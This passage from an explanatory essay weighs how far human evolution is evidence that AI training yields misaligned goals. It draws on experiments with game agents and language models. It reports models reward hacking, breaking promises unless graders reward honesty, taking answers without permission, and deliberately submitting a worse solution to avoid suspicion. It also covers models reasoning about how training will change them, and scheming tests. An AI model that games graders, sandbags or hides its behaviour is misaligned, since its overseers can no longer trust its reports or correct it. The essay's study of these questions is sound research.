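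Another objection is that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. The essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that neural networks' bias towards simple patterns helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations, but helps much less with behaviour that accords with human values. The essay doesn't attribute this to AI systems misunderstanding what their supervisors want. Millidge's evidence is strongest on that point, since text contains a huge amount of information about human values. He admits that he doesn't fully understand how to give a learning agent the values it can describe.

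Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people examine each discovery before the AI builds on it, they can tell it what they want as new options appear. If the AI goes through hundreds of discoveries alone, it has only its original motives to guide it. Byrnes leans towards pessimism in that case, but notes that people already leave the future to their children without knowing what those children will choose, and are mostly happy with that. Developers could try to give AI systems similar social and moral drives, though he doesn't think ordinary training does this by default.

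### What AI could not do in early 2025

Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, but it has since done so. In July 2026, a public OpenAI model proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in an hour, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable, working alone, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Others had verified the result by the next morning, according to Roytburg's (2026) *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

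In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a language model had first solved even a somewhat famous problem only six months earlier. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the million-dollar Millennium problems by the end of the year.

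Byrnes also wrote that public AI models lacked the full cycle of generating, judging and accumulating ideas to any significant degree. AI models can clearly generate good ideas now. Their ability to judge ideas is harder to assess, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Byrnes had argued that human mathematicians, unlike AI, could make progress without such a checker. But Lean only confirms that a step is valid, and most valid steps lead nowhere useful. If a proof depended on 100 choices between two valid steps, only one of them useful, blind guessing would have about one chance in 10³⁰ of getting every choice right, so Claude must have had some sense of which approaches were promising.

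An earlier attempt on the same problem supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of a certain function lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios, in *AI is changing math* (2026), that the work showed AI could do interesting research as well as solve specific problems people give it.

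The evidence that AI systems accumulate knowledge is weaker. To write a proof of 17 million lines, Claude and Alpöge must have built on a great many earlier steps. But Byrnes meant something more lasting, as when scientists abandon a mistaken idea and the next generation's textbooks leave it out. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its latest manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organize groups to understand them. People still do much of the work of turning AI results into shared knowledge.

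The strongest results also come from fields with automatic checks. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that reports of security flaws in software such as Firefox and OpenSSL have risen sharply this year, and a computer can often test whether a suspected flaw is real. The count doesn't separate flaws that AI found alone from those it helped people find. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, they would not yet have discernment in every field, which Byrnes thinks would make a sharp left turn possible.

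These results are some evidence that the transition Byrnes predicted has started, at least in mathematics. They don't show that goals fail during the transition, because Lean accepts any correct proof, whatever its author wants. They also show that AI abilities can jump within months without the bottleneck that Pope says caused the human jump. Pope allowed for this but expected the gains to be less general than those of humans, which fits the pattern so far. The results somewhat weaken Millidge's argument that acting in the world is much harder than understanding values, because he cited the struggles of AI agents in 2024 as evidence.

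Optimists who expect people to check each step have the most to reconsider. Someone reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to read the Riemann proof. Mathematicians could accept it within a day because they trusted Lean to check it. If an AI produced an equally long plan for running a company or designing its own successor, people would have to rely on their own much slower judgement, or on another AI whose goals they would also need to trust.

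## What do experiments on trained AI systems show?

Researchers can train an AI system in one setting and see what it pursues in another. The first clear results came from simple video games, and newer ones come from language models.

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies skilfully and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin. This happened consistently when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting values.

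An agent that always runs to the right will get many coins without looking for them, so getting the coin doesn't show that an agent learned to seek it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept running when it missed the coin, and its small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

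A small change in training mostly fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to get coins wherever they were.

CoinRun therefore supports the possibility claim with a trained AI system, the kind of evidence that someone who doubts the comparison with natural selection would want. It supports the probability claim much less, because the researchers deliberately built levels in which two goals coincided, and adding a few levels in which they differed was enough to separate them. However, developers who don't know which proxy a system has learned won't know which exceptions to add.

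Another of Langosco's games is closer to the human case. An agent explores a maze, picks up keys and uses each key to open a chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The tests reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless, but the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward. Keys had been scarce during training, as sugar was for our ancestors, and the agent kept gathering them when they became plentiful.

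### Did the mouse fail to learn its goal?

In a third game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

One interpretation is that the mouse failed to learn its goal, since it never learned to seek the cheese. A commenter under Sotala's post defended another, that the mouse kept doing what training had strengthened. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing language models in a similar way. A cognitive pattern is a computation that influences what a model does, can become active in certain contexts, and gains or loses influence during training.

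Some of Langosco's other results fit the second reading better. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until that region was quite large. A mouse that only went to the corner would have missed the cheese in many of those mazes. It had presumably learned something like "go to that part of the maze, then find the cheese", which is hard to describe as a single goal. Different parts of the CoinRun agents had also learned different proxies. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that predicted future reward relied on location.

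But the second reading describes behaviour better than it predicts it. In another maze, the reward was for reaching a yellow diagonal line, so training strengthened heading for yellow things and heading for lines equally. When researchers then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Knowing exactly what training had rewarded would not have been enough to predict this, because the choice depended on the network's built-in preference for colour over shape. On either reading, training has failed a developer who wanted a mouse that finds cheese.

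### What else does a model learn when it learns to cheat?

Language models start reinforcement learning with far more knowledge than these game agents did, including knowledge of what cheating is. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a model might mark the hardest tests of its program as "skip" so that the program seems to pass. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic reported how learning to reward hack affects the rest of a model's behaviour.

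In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarize a finding that training models on open reward hacking made them misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Other researchers have seen the same effect after training models to write insecure code. The results of such narrow training include harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research, according to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

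A common explanation is that a model trained on human text can imitate many characters, and rewarding it for cheating strengthens the kind of character that cheats and does other bad things too. Belyaev's followers explain the foxes' floppy ears in a similar way.

Inoculation prompting is one remedy that fits this explanation. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this exercise, so cheating is no longer a sign of bad character, just as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar. Højmark and colleagues explain it differently, saying that the instruction reduces the mismatch between what developers ask for and what they reward. They report that inoculation prompting helps only partially and can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations.

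The Anthropic result involves failures of both outer and inner alignment. The reward was flawed, which is an outer alignment problem. But the model also sabotaged work and gave harmful advice, which nobody had rewarded, so fixing the reward later wouldn't necessarily remove those behaviors.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Suppose one model's goal is to help its users and another's is to please its grader. The two will behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell them apart by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

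They make two copies of the model and train both on invented articles, papers and textbooks. The first copy reads that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing some Python code, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy reads the reverse. Both then write programs, and the researchers calculate:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

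If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points, and the model is following the grader's preference. If it followed the users' preference, the gap would be negative. Reading so much about comprehensions might make any model use them more, but that should raise both copies' rates about equally and cancel out of the gap. The researchers don't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe it or might suspect a test.

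In tests of o3 using this method, versions from later in training sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users against an invented European law, with no grader involved, so the later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The most worrying numbers came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

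| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at nearly the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the large change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The model became honest once it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and that kind of honesty may disappear when the model thinks nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that both sets of documents drew the model's attention to honesty, because the early version broke far fewer promises after reading either set.

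The method worked as expected on models whose motives the researchers had set. It also detected a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The average grader gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, changed far less, and Redwood had independently judged that it had internalized reward hacking less.

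A model's reasoning sometimes shows that it is trying to satisfy a grader. A late version of o3, asked for a random odd number, saw a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. It reasoned that it should therefore give an even number, and answered 4. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42%, so reading a model's reasoning would miss some cases.

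Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect, since vigji didn't find it in Olmo 3. The difference may come from the amount or variety of training, but one failed replication isn't enough to determine which.

### A model that wants what training selects for

According to the argument from evolution, AI systems will pursue proxies for what training favoured, as most people pursue proxies for what natural selection favoured. A model whose goal is reward is more like the rare person who wants as many descendants as possible. Its goal matches what training selected for, so inner alignment has succeeded in this respect, but the reward doesn't perfectly match what its developers want.

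People have good reason to worry about such a model, but not the reason given in the argument from evolution. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the main near-term danger is that these systems try to do well only in ways that someone can check. If developers asked one to help make its successor safe, it might produce a convincing report whose flaws would take years to appear. Its motives might also change during use. Copies of a model can influence one another, for instance through shared text, and could develop long-term aims that none had at the start.

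A model might also please its grader to protect some other goal, such as by avoiding changes its developers would otherwise make to the model. Højmark and colleagues count this as reward-seeking too, and their method can't distinguish it from wanting reward for its own sake. If the later versions of o3 were protecting another goal, they would be examples of what the argument describes after all.

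### Which traits will spread?

Developers would like to know how reinforcement learning will change a model before they start training. In the experiments by Soubki and colleagues, the Price equation accurately accounted for the spread of hint-following, but only after each update had happened. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecasts changes before reinforcement learning starts, based on the language model's existing behaviour.

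The training method scores several answers to the same prompt and compares them. A behaviour's advantage is how much better the answers that contain it score than the rest of their group, on average. In each batch of training,

change in log-weight = k × share × advantage

The log-weight is a number that determines how likely the behaviour is, the share is the fraction of answers that contain it, and k is a constant for the training method. For the same advantage, the log-weight of a behaviour that appears in 10% of answers changes ten times as much as that of one that appears in 1%. A related equation predicts that a score will rise faster when it varies more among the model's answers to the same prompt, because training then has a wider range of answers to select from. Beam's developers estimated k from a single run and used it to predict the gains in each part of the reward. Across 318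 runs, these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The developers could also predict how much a change in the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

Developers can therefore estimate the effect of a reward and change it in advance, but only for behaviour they can see. In a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues gave some answers a trait that the reward ignored. The trait spread if higher-reward answers tended to have it, became rarer if lower-reward answers did, and could never appear if no answer had it at the start. A language model gives almost any short answer some probability, so an unwanted trait may be able to spread even when it is too rare to measure.

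In December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning, and hope that measurements will help to settle arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. The framework predicts that varied training favours general strategies, such as seeking reward, which counts against the view that variety will solve the problem.

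A made-up example shows why variety could favour such strategies. Suppose a model is trained for 10,000 episodes. If every episode involves the same task, a trick that works only on that task can get as much practice as the general strategy "work out what the grader rewards and do it". If the episodes are split evenly across 100 tasks, a trick for one task gets at most 100 episodes of practice, while the general strategy can still get all 10,000. Similarly, in a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. Making such reasoning ten times rarer at the start multiplies the variety it needs by a roughly constant factor.

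More varied training might therefore stop a system from running to the right but make it seek reward instead. Doing what the user wants also works on many tasks, so variety should favour that strategy too. The two strategies earn different scores only when the grader's judgement differs from what the user wants, and then seeking reward scores higher. That makes more variety much safer when the graders are accurate.

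### Teaching good behaviour on purpose

The best evidence that intended values can carry over to new situations comes from OpenAI, where Jagadeesh and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and corrigibility. They had a language model write conversations that call for more than general helpfulness or a refusal, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. In one, a user is writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find a study that the AI cited earlier. A good answer withdraws the claim and offers only evidence that the user can check. Each conversation had its own marking criteria.

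The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computing. One received only standard reinforcement learning data, while the other had 5% of that data replaced with the new conversations. On similar conversations that neither had seen, the second model scored 0.607 and the first 0.406. The second model also did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers hadn't built for this purpose. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of the 53, and the decline was statistically significant on three. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

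To check whether the model had improved only because it had practised the subjects in the evaluations, the researchers trained another model whose 5% consisted only of conversations about health. It improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on coding tasks and deception in written reasoning. When they instead left out all conversations about health and science, the model still improved across ten evaluations of physical and mental health.

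Teaching a model to behave well in conversations about health can make it cheat less at coding. This is the counterpart of the reward hacking result, where teaching a model to cheat at coding can make it behave worse in unrelated situations. If training one good behaviour encourages others, the way training a bad one does, developers don't have to foresee every situation.

The good behaviour also partly persisted when Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Afterwards, the model previously trained to show the good traits still behaved better than the baseline model, and its behaviour had worsened less. It was also harder to steer into harmful behaviour with prompts. The researchers say they still need to work out what causes this resistance.

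OpenAI's released models have improved on these traits from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Corrigibility remains one of the weaker traits, which is unfortunate because developers would rely on it to correct a model's other faults.

These results are good evidence against a strong form of the probability claim, that training nearly always leads to the wrong goals whatever developers do. A small amount of well-chosen data improved behaviour in many situations that it didn't cover. But a score of 0.607 is compatible with a lot of bad behaviour. A reward-seeking model could also have scored better on tests of honesty because it learned from the new conversations that graders like honesty.

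Building on the two OpenAI studies, researchers could test this by taking the model that practised good traits and training it on documents in which graders reward broken promises. If the model still kept its promises, its honesty would not depend on pleasing the grader. If it broke them as often as the late version of o3, the improvement would be much less reassuring.

### Testing models that know about tests

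Apollo Research used to focus on testing models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers don't share. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that this testing now came second to research into how scheming arises, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

One reason is that a more capable model is better at recognizing a test. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflict between users and graders directly into a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Another model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that choice. The planted documents are meant to avoid this problem, but a future model might recognize those as a test too. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report about a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers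 without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A model may also think about how training will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, without being prompted to think about this, sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might make it more likely to misbehave later. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. But a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training and so keep those goals.

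Rare behaviour is hard to find in tests, even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The honesty test used about 300 samples for each measurement. If a model did something dangerous in one of every 10,000 situations, there would be a 97% chance that 300 samples contained no example of it. If that model were used a million times a day, it would do the dangerous thing about 100 times.

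None of these experiments tests the severity claim, since no system in them had a real chance to overpower its developers. They can't settle the timing claim either, though a series of measurements helps more than a single one. Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, while OpenAI's later released models scored better on good traits. These trends are compatible, because the o3 run left out safety training and a reward-seeking model might also score well on good traits. Researchers can extend both series with each new model, but every measurement will come from a model that people could still retrain or switch off.

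## How much does the human case add as evidence?

Most people who use the argument from evolution think it is a bad sign for AI that humans care about things other than spreading their genes. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, asked whether the opposite would have been worse. Selection changes genes according to the behaviour they produce, much as training changes an AI's parameters. If selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes, we might expect training to produce AI systems that care only about preserving their parameters. Such systems would have good reason to resist correction, because it would change their parameters. An observation supports a conclusion only if its absence would have counted against it, so if that outcome would have been alarming, people's interest in other things can't be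 alarming as well.

Garfinkel wasn't sure he endorsed this argument, which struck him as a little sophistic. It matches genes with parameters, whereas proponents of the argument from evolution match fitness with the training objective. On their reading, if people wanted only fitness, that would suggest that AI systems will want whatever their training rewards. That would be good for developers with an accurate objective, but bad for developers whose graders make mistakes. So the human outcome could be evidence that training misses its target without being evidence, on balance, that AI is dangerous. The probability claim is only about missing the target, so Garfinkel's challenge doesn't undermine it.

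Another commenter in the same thread argued that the human example hardly matters either way. Accepting that many goals fit the same training is already enough to reach the alarming conclusion, and the commenter didn't think human evolution was much evidence of anything further, mainly because people are trying to align AI and nobody was trying to align humans. The commenter thought the example was useful only for answering people who assume that the simplest goal consistent with training will be the one the developers wanted.

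This seems right about the possibility claim. But we need cases to learn how often a system ends up with a bad goal, because knowing that many goals fit the training isn't enough.

### Reluctance to kill

Garfinkel proposed a different way to use the human case: pick a behavior that evolution mostly selected against and see how well people still avoid it. He gave a B minus to human reluctance to kill as a model for training AI systems not to kill, because the reluctance is strong in most people but weakens with unfamiliar weapons such as drones.

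He also described what would have changed the grade. He would worry more if the reluctance had not carried over to modern weapons at all, or if people had no inner aversion to killing and held back only because of the consequences. He would be more comfortable if people never killed for strange abstract goals. Looking at people's reluctance to kill is a better test than asking whether they want fitness, because we can say beforehand which results would be reassuring.

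The grade is still hard to interpret. Garfinkel admits that killing often paid off for our ancestors and that their environment had limited variety. People may kill in wars because selection sometimes favoured killing, rather than because an aversion to it failed to carry over to new conditions. The replier thought even "medium-reassuring" was too generous unless AI systems were trained in situations like our ancestors', with similar senses and some kind of body. They preferred to study such questions in language models, because researchers know far more about a model's training data than about life in the ancestral environment.

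An occasional failure to acquire a value may also matter less among humans than among AIs. If 1% of people felt no reluctance to kill, the other 99% could usually restrain them. But all copies of an AI model have the same parameters, so if training has a 1% chance of failing to produce that reluctance, there is a 1% chance that every copy lacks it.

Most human victims could also fight back, or had friends who could. People are much less gentle with creatures that can't. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* finds human niceness encouraging, but a commenter on it pointed out that very few people are vegan, and feared that an AI would treat humans the way most humans treat ants. Another commenter asked how rare a sufficiently nice person is. Picking the nicest of n people takes only log₂ n bits of selection, or about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The reply was somewhere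 between one in ten and one in 100 million, and even one in 100 million is only 27 bits. Developers apply far more selection than that, but, as the commenter conceded, they may have to select for something that merely correlates with niceness.

### Starting from even odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, shows what the disagreement is about. Compare two hypotheses, that training processes usually miss their target and that they usually hit it. Then

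new odds = old odds × (chance of the human outcome if they usually miss) / (chance of the human outcome if they usually hit)

Suppose you start at even odds on whether training usually misses its target or usually hits it. If the human outcome is 90% likely when training usually misses and 10% likely when it usually hits, the odds become 9 to 1, and your belief that training usually misses rises from 50% to 90%. Now suppose evolution has peculiarities that would often have made humans miss fitness anyway, so the outcome is 50% likely even if training usually hits. The odds become only 1.8 to 1, and your belief rises to about 64%. If those peculiarities made the outcome 90% likely on both hypotheses, your belief would stay at 50%.

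Pope argues that the human case adds almost no evidence about the sharp left turn, though he is not arguing about misalignment in general. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he says Soares treats the human jump in abilities as nearly certain if optimization processes generally cause such jumps, and nearly impossible otherwise. Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain either way. Mowshowitz agrees that an outcome that was bound to happen is no evidence, but doubts that this one was bound to happen.

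One of Pope's examples does apply to goals. In it, learners simply do what they are trained to do. Pope thinks this assumption is false, but closer to the truth than most of his opponents believe. If it were true, the result for AI would be fairly benign. But each human brain starts learning from scratch, so people in modern surroundings could depart from what fitness requires even if their learning never went wrong.

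How far to raise the 10% figure depends on disputed facts about evolution, including whether a genome could reliably produce an organism that wants fitness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer peralice, claims that genes cannot specify an organism that reliably grows up to want a highly abstract goal in any environment. Some possible brains would want fitness, but perhaps no genome of reasonable size reliably builds them. If so, selection was bound to fail, and we can infer very little from its failure about whether developers will fail, because they train the network directly.

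How far to raise the 10% also depends on whether our ancestors had any concept of reproductive success that selection could strengthen into a goal. It should go up a lot if they had none, and less if they could count grandchildren but selection still didn't make having them their main ambition. Slow feedback is a weaker reason to raise it, because developers with long-term aims also get slow feedback.

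The answer also depends on how we describe the outcome. "People don't want genetic fitness" leaves out that most people want children. Suppose a near miss like this is 30% likely if training usually misses its target and 40% likely if it usually hits. The odds that training usually misses are then multiplied by 0.75, so someone who started at 50% would drop to 43%. These figures are made up, but they show how a fuller description could make the human case mildly good news.

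The starting point matters as much as the evidence. Someone who starts at 10% instead of 50% ends up at 50% using the more alarming numbers (90% and 10%), but at only 17% using the milder ones (90% and 50%). Garfinkel says that when a risk is hard to analyse, evidence and arguments can move people only so far from their starting point. He has the impression that some people who worry about AI start near 50%, while he starts low and needs persuading. He counts the evolution of human intelligence and values as a single data point that differs from the AI case in many important ways.

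People can also count the same evidence twice. Mowshowitz suspects that Pope can't see why anyone keeps citing evolution because he has already absorbed its lesson from other sources. The same caution applies to proponents, because if a theory of how optimization goes wrong came partly from thinking about humans, the human case isn't independent confirmation of it.

### A world in which people wanted fitness

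Mowshowitz imagines a history in which civilization took millions of years of slow, steady progress and people consciously aimed at genetic fitness above most other things. Learning that this was our history would surely make anyone more hopeful about AI, so he argues that our actual history must be evidence for being less hopeful.

Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible and would contradict nearly all his models of how optimizing processes gain abilities. Mowshowitz thinks he could easily write a novel about a society that honours people for maximizing their fitness. A commenter objects that writing it wouldn't make the world plausible, because the author might have to hide large gaps in it.

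Mowshowitz's logic is sound, but the effect may be tiny. Suppose the imagined world had a 2% chance of arising if training usually hits its target and no chance otherwise. Finding ourselves in that world would prove that training usually hits its target, but not finding ourselves in it raises the probability that training doesn't from 50% to only 50.5%, because we would expect that result on either hypothesis.

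### One species

Even if evolution were just like AI training, humans would be one case. Suppose that before looking at humans, you considered every possible rate of mismatch, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. A standard result called the rule of succession then gives the chance that the next case is a mismatch as

(mismatches so far + 1) / (cases so far + 2)

After one mismatch in one case, the probability is 2/3, or about 67%. After ten mismatches in ten cases, it would be about 92%. The earlier example reached 90% from a single case only because it allowed just two possibilities, which were sharply different.

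Other species don't supply the missing cases. No fox or crow seems to want genetic fitness, but an animal that can't form the idea would fail to want it whether training usually hits its target or usually misses it. However many such species we observe, the odds between those two possibilities stay the same. Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* tries to count intelligent species other than ours by the absence of their ruins, but nobody knows how many there were to count.

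We could ask this question only if our species had survived so far, but a species that cared only about its descendants would also have good reason to study AI. This selection bias therefore weakens reassurance drawn from human survival more than it weakens the observation that people want things other than genetic fitness.

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* raises two doubts about its optimistic conclusion. First, once people learned to have sex without pregnancy, those whose desires had strayed too far from reproduction may have dropped out of the gene pool, leaving those who also wanted families. Second, no human has yet been able to kill everyone, although some who gained great power killed a large share of the people then alive. Human restraint has thus mostly been shown by individuals whom others could stop, so it is poor evidence against the severity claim.

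### When there is direct evidence

The evolution analogy is now obsolete as evidence about AI, according to peralice, because researchers can train systems and see how they behave in new situations. In 2005, broad analogies of this kind may have deserved a place in a best guess about AI. peralice makes the comparison with estimates of war casualties. The fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people is a reasonable starting point for estimating the casualties of the next war, but it would be absurd to use it for the war between Russia and Ukraine, where even poor direct evidence is far better.

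The stronger the direct evidence about AI, the less the human case changes the conclusion. On the milder figure, the human case multiplies the odds of "usually misses" by 1.8. If experiments on AI favoured "usually hits" by 20 to 1, someone who started at even odds would give "usually misses" a probability of about 8% with the human case and 5% without it. If the experiments favoured "usually hits" by only 2 to 1, those probabilities would be 47% and 33%.

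Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think the direct evidence is strong. They run the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, they write, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. They also object to Yudkowsky and Soares citing AI misbehaviour such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery as a sign of alien drives, because humans do all of these things.

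Yudkowsky and Soares reply that language models are "noisy sources of evidence", because developers trained them repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could doubt anybody's friendliness this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

The cookie example works because we know a lot about coworkers apart from their cookies. They have human drives, and very few people have ever poisoned an office. With an AI, training selected for the friendly behaviour, so a system that wanted to help and a system that wanted high grades would both show it. Ordinary conversations do little to distinguish the two, but experiments that change what a model believes about its grader can. The late version of o3 kept its promises mainly when it expected a reward for honesty,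 which is a reason to trust everyday friendliness less. But this too is direct evidence about AI and doesn't depend on human evolution.

Barnett and colleagues also offer their own analogy. A person who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably come to condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". This is a closer match for how training changes a network, but it is still an analogy, and people who condemn a practice may still engage in it. Medieval Christian merchants found many ways around the Church's ban on usury.

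### When there isn't

Nobody has direct evidence about systems more capable than any yet tested. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the central difficulty, because methods tested only on weak systems have to work the first time on one that could overpower humanity. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line between the two kinds of system. They note that Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can still find and fix problems.

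For such systems, peralice's comparison changes, because forecasting a much more capable AI is like forecasting the next war when past wars are the only evidence. Recent wars between similar armies would still be a better guide than the average of all wars, and in most respects today's AI systems are a better guide than evolution. Unlike any experiment on AI, the human case involves agents that became far more capable than the process that shaped them. But evolution had no way to detect or respond to what humans did with their abilities, so even here the human case is weak evidence about AI whose developers can do both.

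Pope would throw out evidence from the human case altogether, because AI lacks what he thinks caused the human jump. Mowshowitz objects that by this standard we would have to discard most reasoning from comparable cases, since the causes always differ somewhat. Pope replies that most pairs of facts have no useful bearing on each other. For example, he can learn nothing about North Korea's nuclear weapons from the dust on his pillow.

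How strong the human case is as evidence about AI seems to depend on whether AI shares its causes. Suppose a house burns down. If nobody knows why, the owner next door should worry a little more. If a candle started the fire and the owner next door has no candles, the fire is nearly irrelevant. If the cause was probably a candle but might have been wiring that the whole street shares, the right level of worry is somewhere in between. For the sharp left turn, Pope thinks we have found the cause and that AI doesn't share it, while Mowshowitz thinks a shared cause is still possible. Given how little anyone knows about the origins of human culture, the in-between answer looks right. For goals, more of the candidate causes are known, and several of them, such as the small genome, don't apply to AI.

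### Evidence or illustration?

Some people mention evolution to explain an idea that would otherwise sound far-fetched, rather than as evidence for it. Mowshowitz says that without the example, most listeners would think the speaker had made a giant leap. A commenter on peralice's essay argued, without relying on biology, that adjusting a complicated system until it scores well doesn't teach you how it achieves the score, so you can't safely predict what it will do in new conditions. The commenter sees evolution as one piece of evidence for this argument, not as the argument itself.

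*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also rejects using the human case as an illustration. It argues that a comparison close enough to support the strong conclusion should also work as evidence, and peralice thinks the human case doesn't. A looser comparison would leave listeners believing they understand AI when they don't. The essay compares explaining AI to teaching someone how rockets move in space. Nothing in daily life moves that way, so an honest teacher explains the physics without offering a comparison.

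That is too strict, because an illustration can be accurate about one thing and wrong about others. Teachers compare electric current to water in a pipe, which correctly illustrates that a narrower path lets less through. The comparison misleads only if a student concludes that electricity will pour out of a cut wire. The human case correctly illustrates that selecting for a result can produce a creature that wants something else. A listener who concludes that AI training will therefore go wrong most of the time makes the same kind of mistake as that student, and speakers who leave that impression uncorrected are using an illustration as evidence.

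CoinRun is now a clearer example of the same point, because everyone agrees on what its agents were rewarded for and anyone can repeat the training. But its agents could only run and jump. Humans are still the only example of a mismatch in something that can read about its own origins, understand what selection favoured and keep wanting other things.
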